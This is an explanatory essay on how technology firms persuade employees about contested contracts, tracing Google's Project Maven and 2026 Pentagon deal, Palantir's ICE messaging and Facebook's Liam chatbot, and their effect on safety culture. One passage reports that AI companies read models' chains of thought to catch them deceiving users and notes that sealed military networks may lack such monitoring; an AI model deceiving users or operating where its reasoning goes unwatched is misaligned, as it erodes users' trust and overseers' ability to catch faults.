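# How technology companies persuade their own staff about contested products, and what this does to safety culture

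## What internal persuasion and safety culture mean

Internal persuasion is what a company's leaders do to win their own employees over to a decision. Technology companies do this often because their staff have objected openly to military contracts, work for border agencies and products they thought unsafe. A contested product is a product, contract or use of technology that a visible part of the staff or the public objects to on moral or safety grounds. An internal persuasion campaign is a planned effort by leaders to move employees towards a view of such a product or of a disputed policy. Leaders may use memos, talking points (prepared answers for employees to use with colleagues, family or the public) and all-hands meetings, which are open to the whole staff of a company or division and where executives usually take questions.

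These campaigns matter for safety because their audience often includes the people who would be first to notice that a system is dangerous. A campaign could leave those people better informed and more willing to speak up, but it could also lead them to abandon sound doubts or keep their doubts to themselves.

A campaign is meant to win readers' approval, unlike plain information, such as a notice that work on a contract starts in June. It also differs from an order, which an employee can carry out while thinking it foolish, and from suppression of speech, where managers delete a discussion thread, threaten the people in it, or bind staff with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. Real cases mix these. The leaders who explain a contract to staff also set their pay, so even a mild memo puts some pressure on them. The communication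 blog The Perfect Response objects to a journalist's remark that Wal-Mart "persuades" its workers to oppose unions. By the blogger's account, workers who tried to unionise would lose their jobs or see their unit close, which is coercion. On this view, persuasion leaves people free to refuse without a penalty.

### Three tests and an invented memo

Bakir, Herring and colleagues (2019) distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation in *Organized Persuasive Communication*. They call persuasion consensual when people agree freely and know the relevant facts. This rules out deception, as well as threats and rewards that push people to a conclusion they would otherwise reject. They count lying, distortion, omission and misdirection (true statements that draw attention away from the problem) as deception. An emotional appeal can be consensual, and so can a one-way message, since they think it unrealistic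 to demand an equal dialogue every time someone addresses a large audience.

It follows that a company's message can be tested for accuracy and completeness. It need not include everything, but under the working rule in Bakir and colleagues, persuaders may not omit or distort a fact if people who knew it would not have been persuaded. A third test, whether staff can answer back, is stricter than anything Bakir and colleagues require. It matters because employees often know things about a product that the executives promoting it do not. Edgar Schein (2014), a scholar of organisational culture, describes persuasion programmes and rules that failed to get enough doctors to wash their hands. Someone then brought groups of doctors together and sincerely asked them why. They cited inconvenience and lost time, and their answers led to the easy-to-reach hand-washing boxes that are now common. This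 is only an anecdote, but the earlier programmes had evidently been answering an objection that the doctors didn't hold.

In a hypothetical case, the leaders of a company that sells software for detecting objects in aerial photographs have signed a contract with a coastguard. Several hundred employees object because the coastguard turns back migrants' boats. The head of the division writes to all staff that the software will help crews find people in distress, and that it found 96 of every 100 boats in trials. She adds that the company's ethics committee has reviewed the contract and that she will take questions at an all-hands meeting on Thursday.

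Every sentence in the memo is true, but the memo is incomplete. It doesn't mention that the trials took place in daylight on calm seas, or that the contract contains any-lawful-use terms, which let a government customer use an AI system for any purpose the law allows. Under those terms, the coastguard may use the software to intercept boats as well as to rescue people from them. Many readers whom the memo persuaded would have reconsidered had they known either fact. The memo also omits the contract's price, but that is fair enough because the price probably would have changed few minds.

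Whether staff can answer back depends on how the executives handle questions at Thursday's meeting. If an engineer can ask about the sea conditions, get a straight answer in front of everyone and not be punished for asking, the meeting will correct most of what was wrong with the memo. If the executives answer only questions they picked beforehand, the memo's omission will remain uncorrected and staff will have a fair idea of which questions to avoid.

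### Why technology companies have to persuade

Managers at AI companies have good reason to listen to specialists' complaints, because unhappy specialists can easily leave and are harder to replace than in many other industries. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviewed six years of campaigning by AI researchers and engineers and attributed much of their success to the scarcity of AI specialists. Estimates of their number then ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, had advised researchers to "vote with their feet".

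These figures are old, and Belfield expected a growing supply of graduates to reduce workers' bargaining power unless demand grew as fast. Low union membership and non-disclosure agreements already gave employers an advantage. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) repeats the argument about skill and mobility but relies partly on Belfield, so it adds little independent evidence.

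Software engineers are also used to criticising one another's code and designs in writing as part of the job, and many see no reason to stop when the subject is a contract. The activists' most prominent campaign opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract at Google. Belfield lists corporate mailing lists and internal chat rooms among their tools. An executive who wants to end a discussion there has to win the argument on those same channels or restrict their use.

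Some technology products can also be put to uses their builders did not agree to when they were hired. An engineer at a missile factory knows on the first day what the factory makes, but software that recognises objects in pictures, or a model that writes text, can go to a hospital one year and an army the next. Its builders often learn of a use only when a customer proposes it. Leaders therefore have to seek agreement again with each new kind of customer, often from people who have already built the product.

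None of this makes persuasion suspect in itself. Leaders may be right. They have usually read the contract and taken legal advice, and the employees who oppose them also run campaigns, with open letters that can omit awkward facts too. Bakir and colleagues use anti-smoking campaigns to show that persuasion can be one-way, emotional and still honest. Leaders also owe reasons to people whose work they are putting to a disputed use, and those reasons can do practical good because, unlike a bare instruction to get on with the work, they give staff something to check. If the head of the division had defended the coastguard contract by saying that an officer checks every detection, an engineer who later found that no officer does so would know that the defence had failed and could report a specific problem.

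### Safety culture, psychological safety and silence

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident. People used it loosely until the same group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants come first and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had replaced the reference to nuclear plants with one to protection and safety in general, and ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces that wording. More plainly, safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation notices, discusses and acts on danger.

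The 1991 report makes managers responsible for building a framework and individuals responsible for responding to it with a "questioning attitude", by asking before they start a task what can go wrong and what would follow. Much of the framework is communication. Senior managers show their commitment partly by often mentioning the importance of safety when they address staff, so the IAEA experts were recommending a form of internal persuasion. They accepted discipline for gross negligence, but not in a form that encourages people to hide errors. They expected every organisation to say it did all this already, so they recommended looking for visible signs, such as how managers talk to staff who are worried because a plant's restart has been delayed for safety reasons.

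Chernobyl also shows the danger of incomplete information. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* describes a review of the accident, which found that nobody had told the operating organisation about the characteristics that made this type of reactor extremely hazardous at low power. Even operators with an excellent questioning attitude would have lacked the information they most needed.

The 1991 report records the agreed view of a group of experts, not the results of a study. They wrote it for an industry whose central hazard nobody disputes, whereas people in AI companies still argue about which hazards are real. The idea of safety culture has nonetheless spread to AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 90% each for "speak-up culture", based on promises such as anonymous reporting of non-compliance. The grades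 cover written commitments, and an employee's experience of using such a channel could be quite different.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, the management scholar Amy Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety also showed more learning behaviour. In remarks quoted on Boston University's *Psychological Safety* page, she distinguishes it from cohesion because close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. A campaign that unites staff may therefore do nothing for psychological safety, and may damage it.

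Employee silence means withholding a concern from people who could act on it. Employees who offer few opinions are not necessarily silent in this sense, because, as *Reading the Wind*, a paper on leaders' negative emotions, notes, they may have none to offer. Complaining to a friend over lunch does not break the silence if the friend can't act on the concern. People can also be silent while talking. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, give the example of someone who makes a neutral comment about workplace behaviour instead of reporting what a colleague did. *I feel I have no voice*, on hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes silence out of fear from silence out of a belief that nothing will change. Leaders could produce the second kind without threatening anybody, by convincing everyone that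 a contract is settled.

### Moral dissent and risk reports

Moral dissent is an objection to what a company chooses to do, such as selling to a military. A risk report is a statement by an employee, made to someone able to act on it, that a system or practice may cause harm. The textbook chapter *Organizational Dissent* instead distinguishes complaints about one's own shifts or pay from dissent on principle, which would include both moral dissent and many risk reports. Separating the two matters for safety because leaders can properly respond to them in different ways. They can hear out moral dissent, disagree and go ahead, since no measurement will settle a question such as whether a coastguard ought to turn boats back. A risk report, however, contains a claim that somebody can check, and being senior doesn't help a leader know whether it is true.

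In practice, moral dissent and risk reports overlap. Suppose an engineer on the coastguard project writes to her manager that the company should not help turn boats back, and that in any case the software misses small boats after dark. Her first point is moral dissent and her second is a risk report, though the second also has moral weight because people may drown as a result of the fault. If her manager files the message with the other objections to the contract, the risk report is lost. A colleague who does not object to the contract may have noticed the same fault but kept quiet for fear of looking like an objector. An employee who has lost the moral argument may also turn to a technical one, and leaders cannot tell whether it is sound until somebody tests the software at night.

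### From message to decision

A company's message to its staff affects safety in three steps, any of which can fail. First, the message has to change what employees believe about the product or about what their leaders want to hear. Those beliefs then have to make employees more or less willing to raise concerns. Finally, what employees say or hold back has to change what decision-makers know when they decide.

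Employees don't automatically believe their employer's message, as experiments on belief confirm, because they can see that the employer has an interest in the matter. Talking points may persuade the person reciting them more than the listener, through self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a position because they have had to argue for it.

*Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) sorts people who face a hazard by whether they feel concerned and whether they speak, so it separates people who hide their concern from those who are silent because they have none. In its experiments, someone was about to use a wooden plank that looked too weak for the purpose. Participants who hid their concern worried more, for instance about looking like troublemakers. Those who were silent and unconcerned had seen no problem, and would have felt responsible for raising one if they had.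 The last experiment had only 75 participants, and they explained themselves afterwards, so some of their reasons may be excuses. If the pattern holds in companies, though, a falsely reassuring memo would silence conscientious people without anyone threatening them.

Intimidated employees still have their concerns, but voicing them becomes riskier. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists management practices that researchers often blame for silence, including treating dissent as disloyalty in promotion decisions and routinely failing to respond to suggestions. Punishing one objector may also have a chilling effect, in which employees who saw the punishment but weren't punished themselves speak up less. A campaign can also encourage people to speak up. If the head of the division had written that performance after dark was an open question and asked for test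 results, she might have received reports that nobody would otherwise have thought to send.

When employees speak up, their concerns still have to reach someone who will use them. A manager may soften a report before passing it on, or leaders may neither hear it nor act on it, which *I feel I have no voice* calls the "deaf effect". The head of the coastguard project can't tell from an empty inbox whether the software works after dark, the engineers wrongly believe it does, or they know it doesn't and have decided to keep quiet.

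## Google's Pentagon contracts in 2018 and 2026

Google's employees have twice campaigned against a Pentagon AI contract. In 2018 the company gave up Project Maven after thousands of them objected, but in 2026 it signed a much broader contract on the day that hundreds of them asked it to refuse. Its leaders also changed how they tried to persuade staff. In 2018 they defended the contract for about three months and let a leading critic argue against it on stage. In 2026 managers reportedly told worried staff that Google wouldn't sign, and the main defence of the contract came the day after it was signed.

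### The decision not to announce Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google joined it in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes emails from that month in which Google's sales and communications staff discussed whether to make the deal public.

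Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, feared the publicity. She called the subject "red meat to the media" and worried that journalists would accuse Google of "secretly building AI weapons". She and Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had been presenting the company's AI as humane and open to everyone, and Li wanted to protect that image. In another line of her email, published by The New York Times, she told colleagues to avoid any mention or implication of AI "at ALL COSTS". But Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, expected the news to come out eventually and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?"

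The team agreed that Google should set the narrative quickly but had no press plan, and Google never announced the contract. Google's terms with ECS barred press releases unless both companies consented, and Black wrote that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story in March 2018.

Li had a fair point about headlines. Maven's software marked objects for a person to look at and did not fire weapons, so "AI weapons" would have been a poor description. But leaving out AI would have hidden what made the work contested. The people in the email chain were also thinking about journalists. In the published extracts, nobody suggests telling Google's own engineers, most of whom learned about Maven from the press six months later. Executives then had to defend both the contract and their silence about it.

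### Nine million dollars and three debates

Executives first played down the size of the contract. Greene told a town-hall meeting that it was worth "only" $9 million, according to the New York Times. Black wrote in her email that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She added that as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". This wording better fits the programme's total budget, which Google would presumably have shared with other contractors, though The Intercept took the figure for Google's expected revenue.

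Fifteen million dollars over 18 months is $10 million a year, so Greene may have been quoting roughly one year's income. Even if she was, her figure left out what the sales team found attractive about Maven. Black called the programme "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, for which the department planned a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Black also called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". Leaving out the price was fair in the coastguard memo, but Greene had made the price part of her argument, so her listeners also needed the forecast.

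Google also described the work as harmless. A spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only", and the company called the contract a test on unclassified images, as Fortune (2018) reported. An internal timeline, which The Intercept also obtained, suggests the project was more ambitious than a test. In October 2017, a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would start trying the software the following June. The engineers were already considering "more challenging use-cases".

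Whether this use was offensive depends on whether one considers only what the software did or also why the Pentagon wanted it. The software only marked objects, but the Pentagon wanted it to help analysts better target air strikes against the Islamic State. The spokesperson's answer addressed only what the software did. Many of the objectors cared about the Pentagon's purpose, and a fuller account of the human review could not have resolved their dissent because it was moral.

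Google did let staff respond. The New York Times reported that in April the company held three debates in one day so that offices in different time zones could watch live. Greene defended the contract, and Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who helped lead the opposition, argued against it. Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president and one of the designers of the internet, also took part. This was a good kind of persuasion by the third test in the previous section, because staff could hear the responsible executive and a well-informed opponent together.

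Google's employees continued to protest. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported about 4,000 signatures on the staff petition, which stated that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. Executives meanwhile promised rules, and in mid-April *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) relayed reports that the company was writing ethical principles. A spokesperson later said these would preclude the use of AI in weaponry.

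On Friday 1 June Greene told the cloud division's all-hands meeting that Google would not renew the contract. Work would continue until the contract expired in March 2019, and people who knew of the decision told The Intercept that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts. Six days later the company published its AI principles. In them it pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also promised to refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm" (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* pointed out that the company could still lend the Pentagon its expertise in other ways.

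Greene made her announcement one day after The Intercept published the emails about money, so it's hard to separate the effect of the staff's protest from that of bad press. The concession was also fairly small, because Google only had to let a contract lapse. The principles constrained Google more. Later that year they led it to drop its bid for the $10 billion cloud contract, according to Alex Turner, a research scientist who later helped lead the opposition in 2026.

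### How the weapons pledge disappeared

Palantir and other contractors took over Maven. Inside Google, DeepMind had the strongest reason to watch the weapons pledge, because Google had bought the London AI laboratory in 2014 after promising to keep its technology out of military use. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that about 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts. The letter produced no visible change. That year Google also dismissed more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

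On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that dropped its commitment not to pursue weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing them. The post cited global competition in AI and called on companies and governments to work together on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

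When an interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise, he said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume democratic values would win, so DeepMind needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

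This argument has some merit, because the 2018 principles did contain such a weighing test, in the clause on technologies likely to cause overall harm. But they also excluded weapons outright in a separate clause, which the revision removed. Turner (2026) objects in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. The revision also made it harder for employees to check contracts. Under the 2018 principles, anyone at Google could compare a proposed weapons contract with a list of exclusions. Under the revised ones, only the people who see a contract's terms can weigh its benefits against its harms, and everyone else has to trust them.

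### Assurances before the signature

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the government responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with every military contractor. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Google was still negotiating.

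Turner's essay is the fullest account of what happened inside DeepMind over the next two months. He was a campaigner as well as a witness. He quotes private words only with permission and describes private conversations only briefly. He warns that readers can't verify these descriptions and should weight them accordingly. Other parts are easier to check, because newspapers reported on his petition and court papers include the signatures he helped to collect.

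On 26 February Turner posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel calling on Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on open organising in its large channels, so he noted who had responded and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. Dean had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, while Google stayed silent.

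Turner says that throughout March senior managers told him not to worry and assured him that the leadership cared about these issues and would not sign a deal allowing any lawful use. He didn't believe them, and wrote a memo predicting that Google would give in, citing its government contracts, its antitrust troubles and the vagueness of its new principles. He says the memo did not convince the senior colleagues he showed it to.

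Two other reports lend this some support. In Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, an unnamed DeepMind researcher said that senior management had repeatedly insisted Google would not cave in and had urged employees to trust it. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad". There is decent evidence, then, that managers asked for trust, but the more specific promise, that Google wouldn't sign, comes only from Turner and the unnamed researcher, who may be Turner himself.

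The managers may well have believed their assurances. Contract talks are confidential, and a research manager at DeepMind could have known little about what Google's lawyers were conceding. A sincere assurance can still do harm if the person giving it isn't in a position to know whether it's true, because it can lead employees who might sign a petition or threaten to resign to think they can wait.

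Turner also went through official channels, sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal on 1 April for contract limits and a body to review military work. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who didn't reply to his message. After a reminder, one of them passed him on to subordinates, who seemed keen on the proposal but told him he would hear nothing for months. Turner accepts that there may have been a legitimate reason for the delay, but from outside it looks much like the "deaf effect".

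### What Google signed

On Monday 27 April organisers released a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Reports put the number of signatures between 560 and just over 600. The signatories wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026), and added that the systems make mistakes. They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by refusing all classified work, because it could not see what happened on classified networks. According to Quartz (2026), they also asked Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a standing ethics board that included employees.

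Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Some reports say Google signed a day after the letter, probably because it confirmed the deal on the Tuesday. Google can hardly have considered the letter seriously in the hours before it signed, although executives had known about the objections since February.

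The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". One clause deals with mass surveillance inside the United States and with autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Under it, the models are not meant for either purpose and "should not" be put to it. The contract denies Google any right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

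Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" creates no obligation that Google could enforce. Another lawyer, Amos Toh, adds in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person intervenes between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Bullock thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undo its protections.

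### A memo without an announcement

The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* describes a memo in which the company defended itself to its employees. Several employees have said that Google never announced the contract to them. Given the dates and the wording, the two accounts can both be true, although they seem contradictory.

Kent Walker, the president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, seems to have sent two messages. On the Monday he placed a note in the middle of a routine internal newsletter. He wrote that Google supported the "consensus" that had emerged in the field about lawful use of AI, but according to Transformer he did not mention a deal. Employees found out about it from news stories shared in group chats. Turner heard at 11:45 that night from a group on the messaging app Signal.

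On the Tuesday, after the news was out, Walker sent the memo quoted in the Financial Times. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", he wrote, and he said that Google would continue to do so. This defends military work in general, and nothing the newspaper reports from the memo mentions that Google had signed a contract the day before. That is consistent with *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), in which a DeepMind researcher said about a week later that the nearest thing to a response had been an internal memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

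Employees who had read the news would therefore have taken Walker's memo as a defence of the contract, but others could have read it as a statement of long-standing policy. The researcher said many staff still didn't know about the deal and some had never heard of the letter against it. Journalists who write that Google "announced" the contract in April presumably mean that it confirmed the deal to the press.

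Walker argued that working with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He said Google had done classified work before, on cyber security, veterans' healthcare and translation for diplomats, and that every government could already obtain open-source AI and use it for national security. He added that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs", and agreed that its tools were "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

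The argument from democracy is serious, and Hassabis had made it too. People who believe that authoritarian states will arm themselves with AI can reasonably want the American military to have the best American models. Turner replied that Google could have accepted all of this and still offered the Pentagon some uses while refusing others. The examples of earlier work are a weaker argument. No one has shown them to be inaccurate, but none of the objectors was complaining about veterans' healthcare, which was one of the examples.

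The largest gap concerns the limits on use. Walker told staff which uses were inappropriate, and the contract contains nearly the same words. The Financial Times does not report that he told them Google had no veto or had agreed to adjust its filters on request. Turner and his colleague Andreas Kirsch publicly attacked both terms. If Walker left them out, the memo failed the completeness test drawn from Bakir and colleagues, because the lack of a veto mattered a great deal to the DeepMind researchers who objected.

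Turner describes another reassurance from managers, that the Pentagon would get "only API access". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Most engineers would take the phrase to imply that requests go to Google's own computers, where Google could inspect them. Google's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the deal provided API access, but Turner thinks it likely that the model runs inside a sealed military network with no connection to Google. He calls this a guess, but it is plausible because Google Cloud had said in May 2025 that customers could use Gemini, its main AI model, on isolated systems cleared for secret and top-secret work. If he is right, the managers' statement was true but misleading.

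Turner also raised a safety question that Walker's published reasons don't address. AI companies rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers, to catch it deceiving users. Turner argued that a sealed military network would by default have nobody trained to do this. Other specialists at Google also had technical worries. One researcher told the Financial Times that they were especially concerned because they knew the models' limitations. A memo about pride in national security doesn't address these concerns, which are closer to risk reports than to moral dissent because somebody could find out who monitors the model and how often it fails at a given task.

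### The resignations

The letter kept gathering signatures after the deal and had about 1,000 by early May. Its supporters had failed to stop the deal, so they began asking for transparency and better oversight of military uses. Turner left Google. He had disagreed with the letter's blanket refusal of classified work but signed because he thought it was better than no limit at all, and he was surprised by how little the contract conceded to people with ethical concerns. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June. TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* takes its title from his resignation letter to colleagues.

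Dean left in August. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge, while noting that nothing public connected it with the contract.

Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She stopped work the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and her last day was 20 October. In her parting letter, she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would have a net positive impact on society. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military, so the contract wasn't her only reason for resigning. Kirsch resigned the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them.

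*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a BBC interview in which Liguori said that people at Google were afraid of retaliation and of damaging their careers, and felt watched and unable to speak. She added that in principle she may not criticise Google for the rest of her life, which sounds like a non-disparagement agreement, and that she didn't regard stating facts as criticism. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns safely, strict policies against retaliation and a consistent process for reviewing government contracts. Employees can still be afraid at a company that has all of these. One departing engineer's impression can't show how common the fear is, but she had worked there for three years.

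### Why the outcomes differed

There are only two cases, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a single cause. Some explanations fit the dates better than others.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had left tech workers with less bargaining power by 2026, and that companies now hope AI can replace some of their engineers. Petition signatures fell from about 4,000 in 2018 to about 1,000 in 2026, which is consistent with her account. But the drop may also mean that fewer people objected or that fewer had heard of the contract.

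The 2026 objectors also included the scarce AI specialists whose power Belfield had emphasised. Turner assumed that Google would not be troubled by losing 100 research engineers, and that only a few people who were very hard to replace could sway Pichai. He put his hopes in Dean, who acted publicly for Anthropic but is not known to have threatened to leave over Google's own deal. Scarcity gives employees leverage only if some of them are willing to leave and say so before the decision. About a dozen people had resigned over Maven by the time Google gave way. In 2026 the known resignations all came after Google signed, as did the vote by DeepMind's British staff to unionise, which Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in May in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

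The 2018 campaigners also had an easier request. They wanted Google to let a small contract expire, and they had three months to press for it. The 2026 campaigners hadn't seen the terms of the deal they had to stop, which extended an existing $200 million contract.

Walker pointed to the example of Google's rivals. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Their willingness weakens the case for refusing, because the Pentagon would have got its AI anyway, as Turner concedes about xAI. But Amazon and other large companies had also been in the running for Maven, and Google still withdrew. In 2026, rivals' agreements mainly gave Google's leaders an argument to use on their own staff, that Google was joining a "consensus", although Anthropic, one of the leading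 laboratories, was not part of it.

Pressure from the government is a stronger explanation. Google had watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors for insisting on two exclusions. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the designation stood, the government could threaten Google with the same in any future negotiation. Google faced no comparable threat in 2018. On 11 February, about two weeks before the ultimatum to Anthropic, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build controls for drone swarms. It did so after an internal ethics review, though it told the Pentagon that it lacked resources. The withdrawal fits with government pressure being the cause, because Google could still turn down military work at that point without expecting to be punished. The Next Web suggests another, compatible explanation, that Google distinguishes between building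 a particular weapon and selling general access to its models.

Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the government's clash with Anthropic, when its leaders already wanted more freedom to do military work, so fear of punishment can't fully explain their decisions. Government pressure may explain why they accepted such weak limits, and why they signed in April when the Pentagon's deadline was in July. Anthropic faced the same pressure more directly and refused, so Google could have refused too, though doing so would have been expensive.

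Laura Nolan also said that after Maven, Google closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Organising was still possible at DeepMind, where Turner collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. The restrictions probably mattered more in the rest of the company, where staff could miss an unannounced contract. Executives also had a commercial reason to keep quiet. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that the legal brief signed by its researchers had added to their doubts. If customers see protest by a supplier's staff as a sign of unreliability, the supplier benefits from signing a contract before explaining it to staff.

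On this evidence, government pressure and the leaders' change of mind best explain why Google wanted to sign, while weaker leverage and poorer information help explain why staff couldn't prevent it. Persuasion through Walker's memo probably played a small part, because the memo arrived too late to affect the decision. The earlier assurances may have mattered more. If senior people at DeepMind believed in March that Google would refuse, they had no reason to use whatever influence they had. Turner's failure to persuade them suggests some did believe it, though his account is the only evidence.

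Keeping the contract quiet also harms safety, whatever the contract's merits. An engineer who knows that Gemini makes a certain kind of mistake might report it urgently if they knew that military analysts depend on the model. The researcher who spoke to Fortune said that many of Google's engineers did not know this.

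## Memos, question sheets and scripts

Google's leaders defended the 2026 contract in writing only after they had signed it. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, had prepared its defence before journalists revealed its deportation work in April 2025. 404 Media's *Leaked* showed that Palantir's leaders had posted a message on the workplace chat service Slack, explained the project on an internal wiki, and written question sheets (expected questions with prepared answers) for employees to send to friends and relatives. Texts like these leave a record, so outsiders can compare what a company told its employees with what happened later.

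### How companies put a written campaign together

Most campaigns begin with an event that staff will have to discuss. Palantir's leaders expected a backlash over a new contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. Facebook's leaders were preparing for the 2019 holidays, when employees would meet relatives who had read about privacy breaches and hate speech. Bill Gates responded with a memo to the whole company after two computer worms shook customers' trust in Microsoft in 2001.

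Leaders then choose a frame, meaning the question the message will answer. In the wiki, which 404 Media later published in full in *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, Palantir presented deportation largely as a data problem. It argued that agencies had fragmented records and little trust in their accuracy, so better software would lead to more accurate decisions. Accuracy matters, since officers with a wrong address may raid the wrong home. But a page about data quality does not answer the objection that the deportations themselves are wrong.

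Communications staff usually draft the text, and lawyers check it because a leaked memo can end up in court. Facebook's public relations department wrote the answers employees could give relatives and based them on what executives had already said in public, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Gives Workers a Chatbot to Appease That Prying Uncle*, which summarises a New York Times report. Drafting this way keeps employees in line with the company's public position but tells them little they couldn't have read in a newspaper. Palantir also drew on specialists, and its earlier question sheets about ICE carried the name of its privacy and civil liberties team.

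Companies often divide a campaign into separate messages for different audiences. Akash Jain, the president of Palantir's US government business, gave staff a "quick update" on Slack about "a new set of data integrations and workflows". A wiki covered the detail, including the risks, for people who wanted it, and question sheets were for outsiders.

Objections may then lead to revisions. Palantir promised periodic updates in the wiki, and in 2026 it defended the ICE work again in an internal post. By then employees were voicing concern on Slack, especially after the shootings of protesters. In *Palantir's Employees Are in Crisis*, Tangermann cites WIRED's report that the company maintained its work made a "difference in mitigating risks while enabling targeted outcomes". A revision is most useful when it adds facts that the objectors asked for, and this statement contains none that they could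 check.

### Facebook's answers for relatives

Facebook put its 2019 talking points into a chatbot called Liam. Employees could type in a question a relative might ask and receive suggested replies. Adams reports in *Facebook Creates ‘Liam Bot’ to Help Staff Answer Tricky Questions* that Facebook said employees had requested the chatbot. Facebook had previously emailed them guidance on what to tell relatives.

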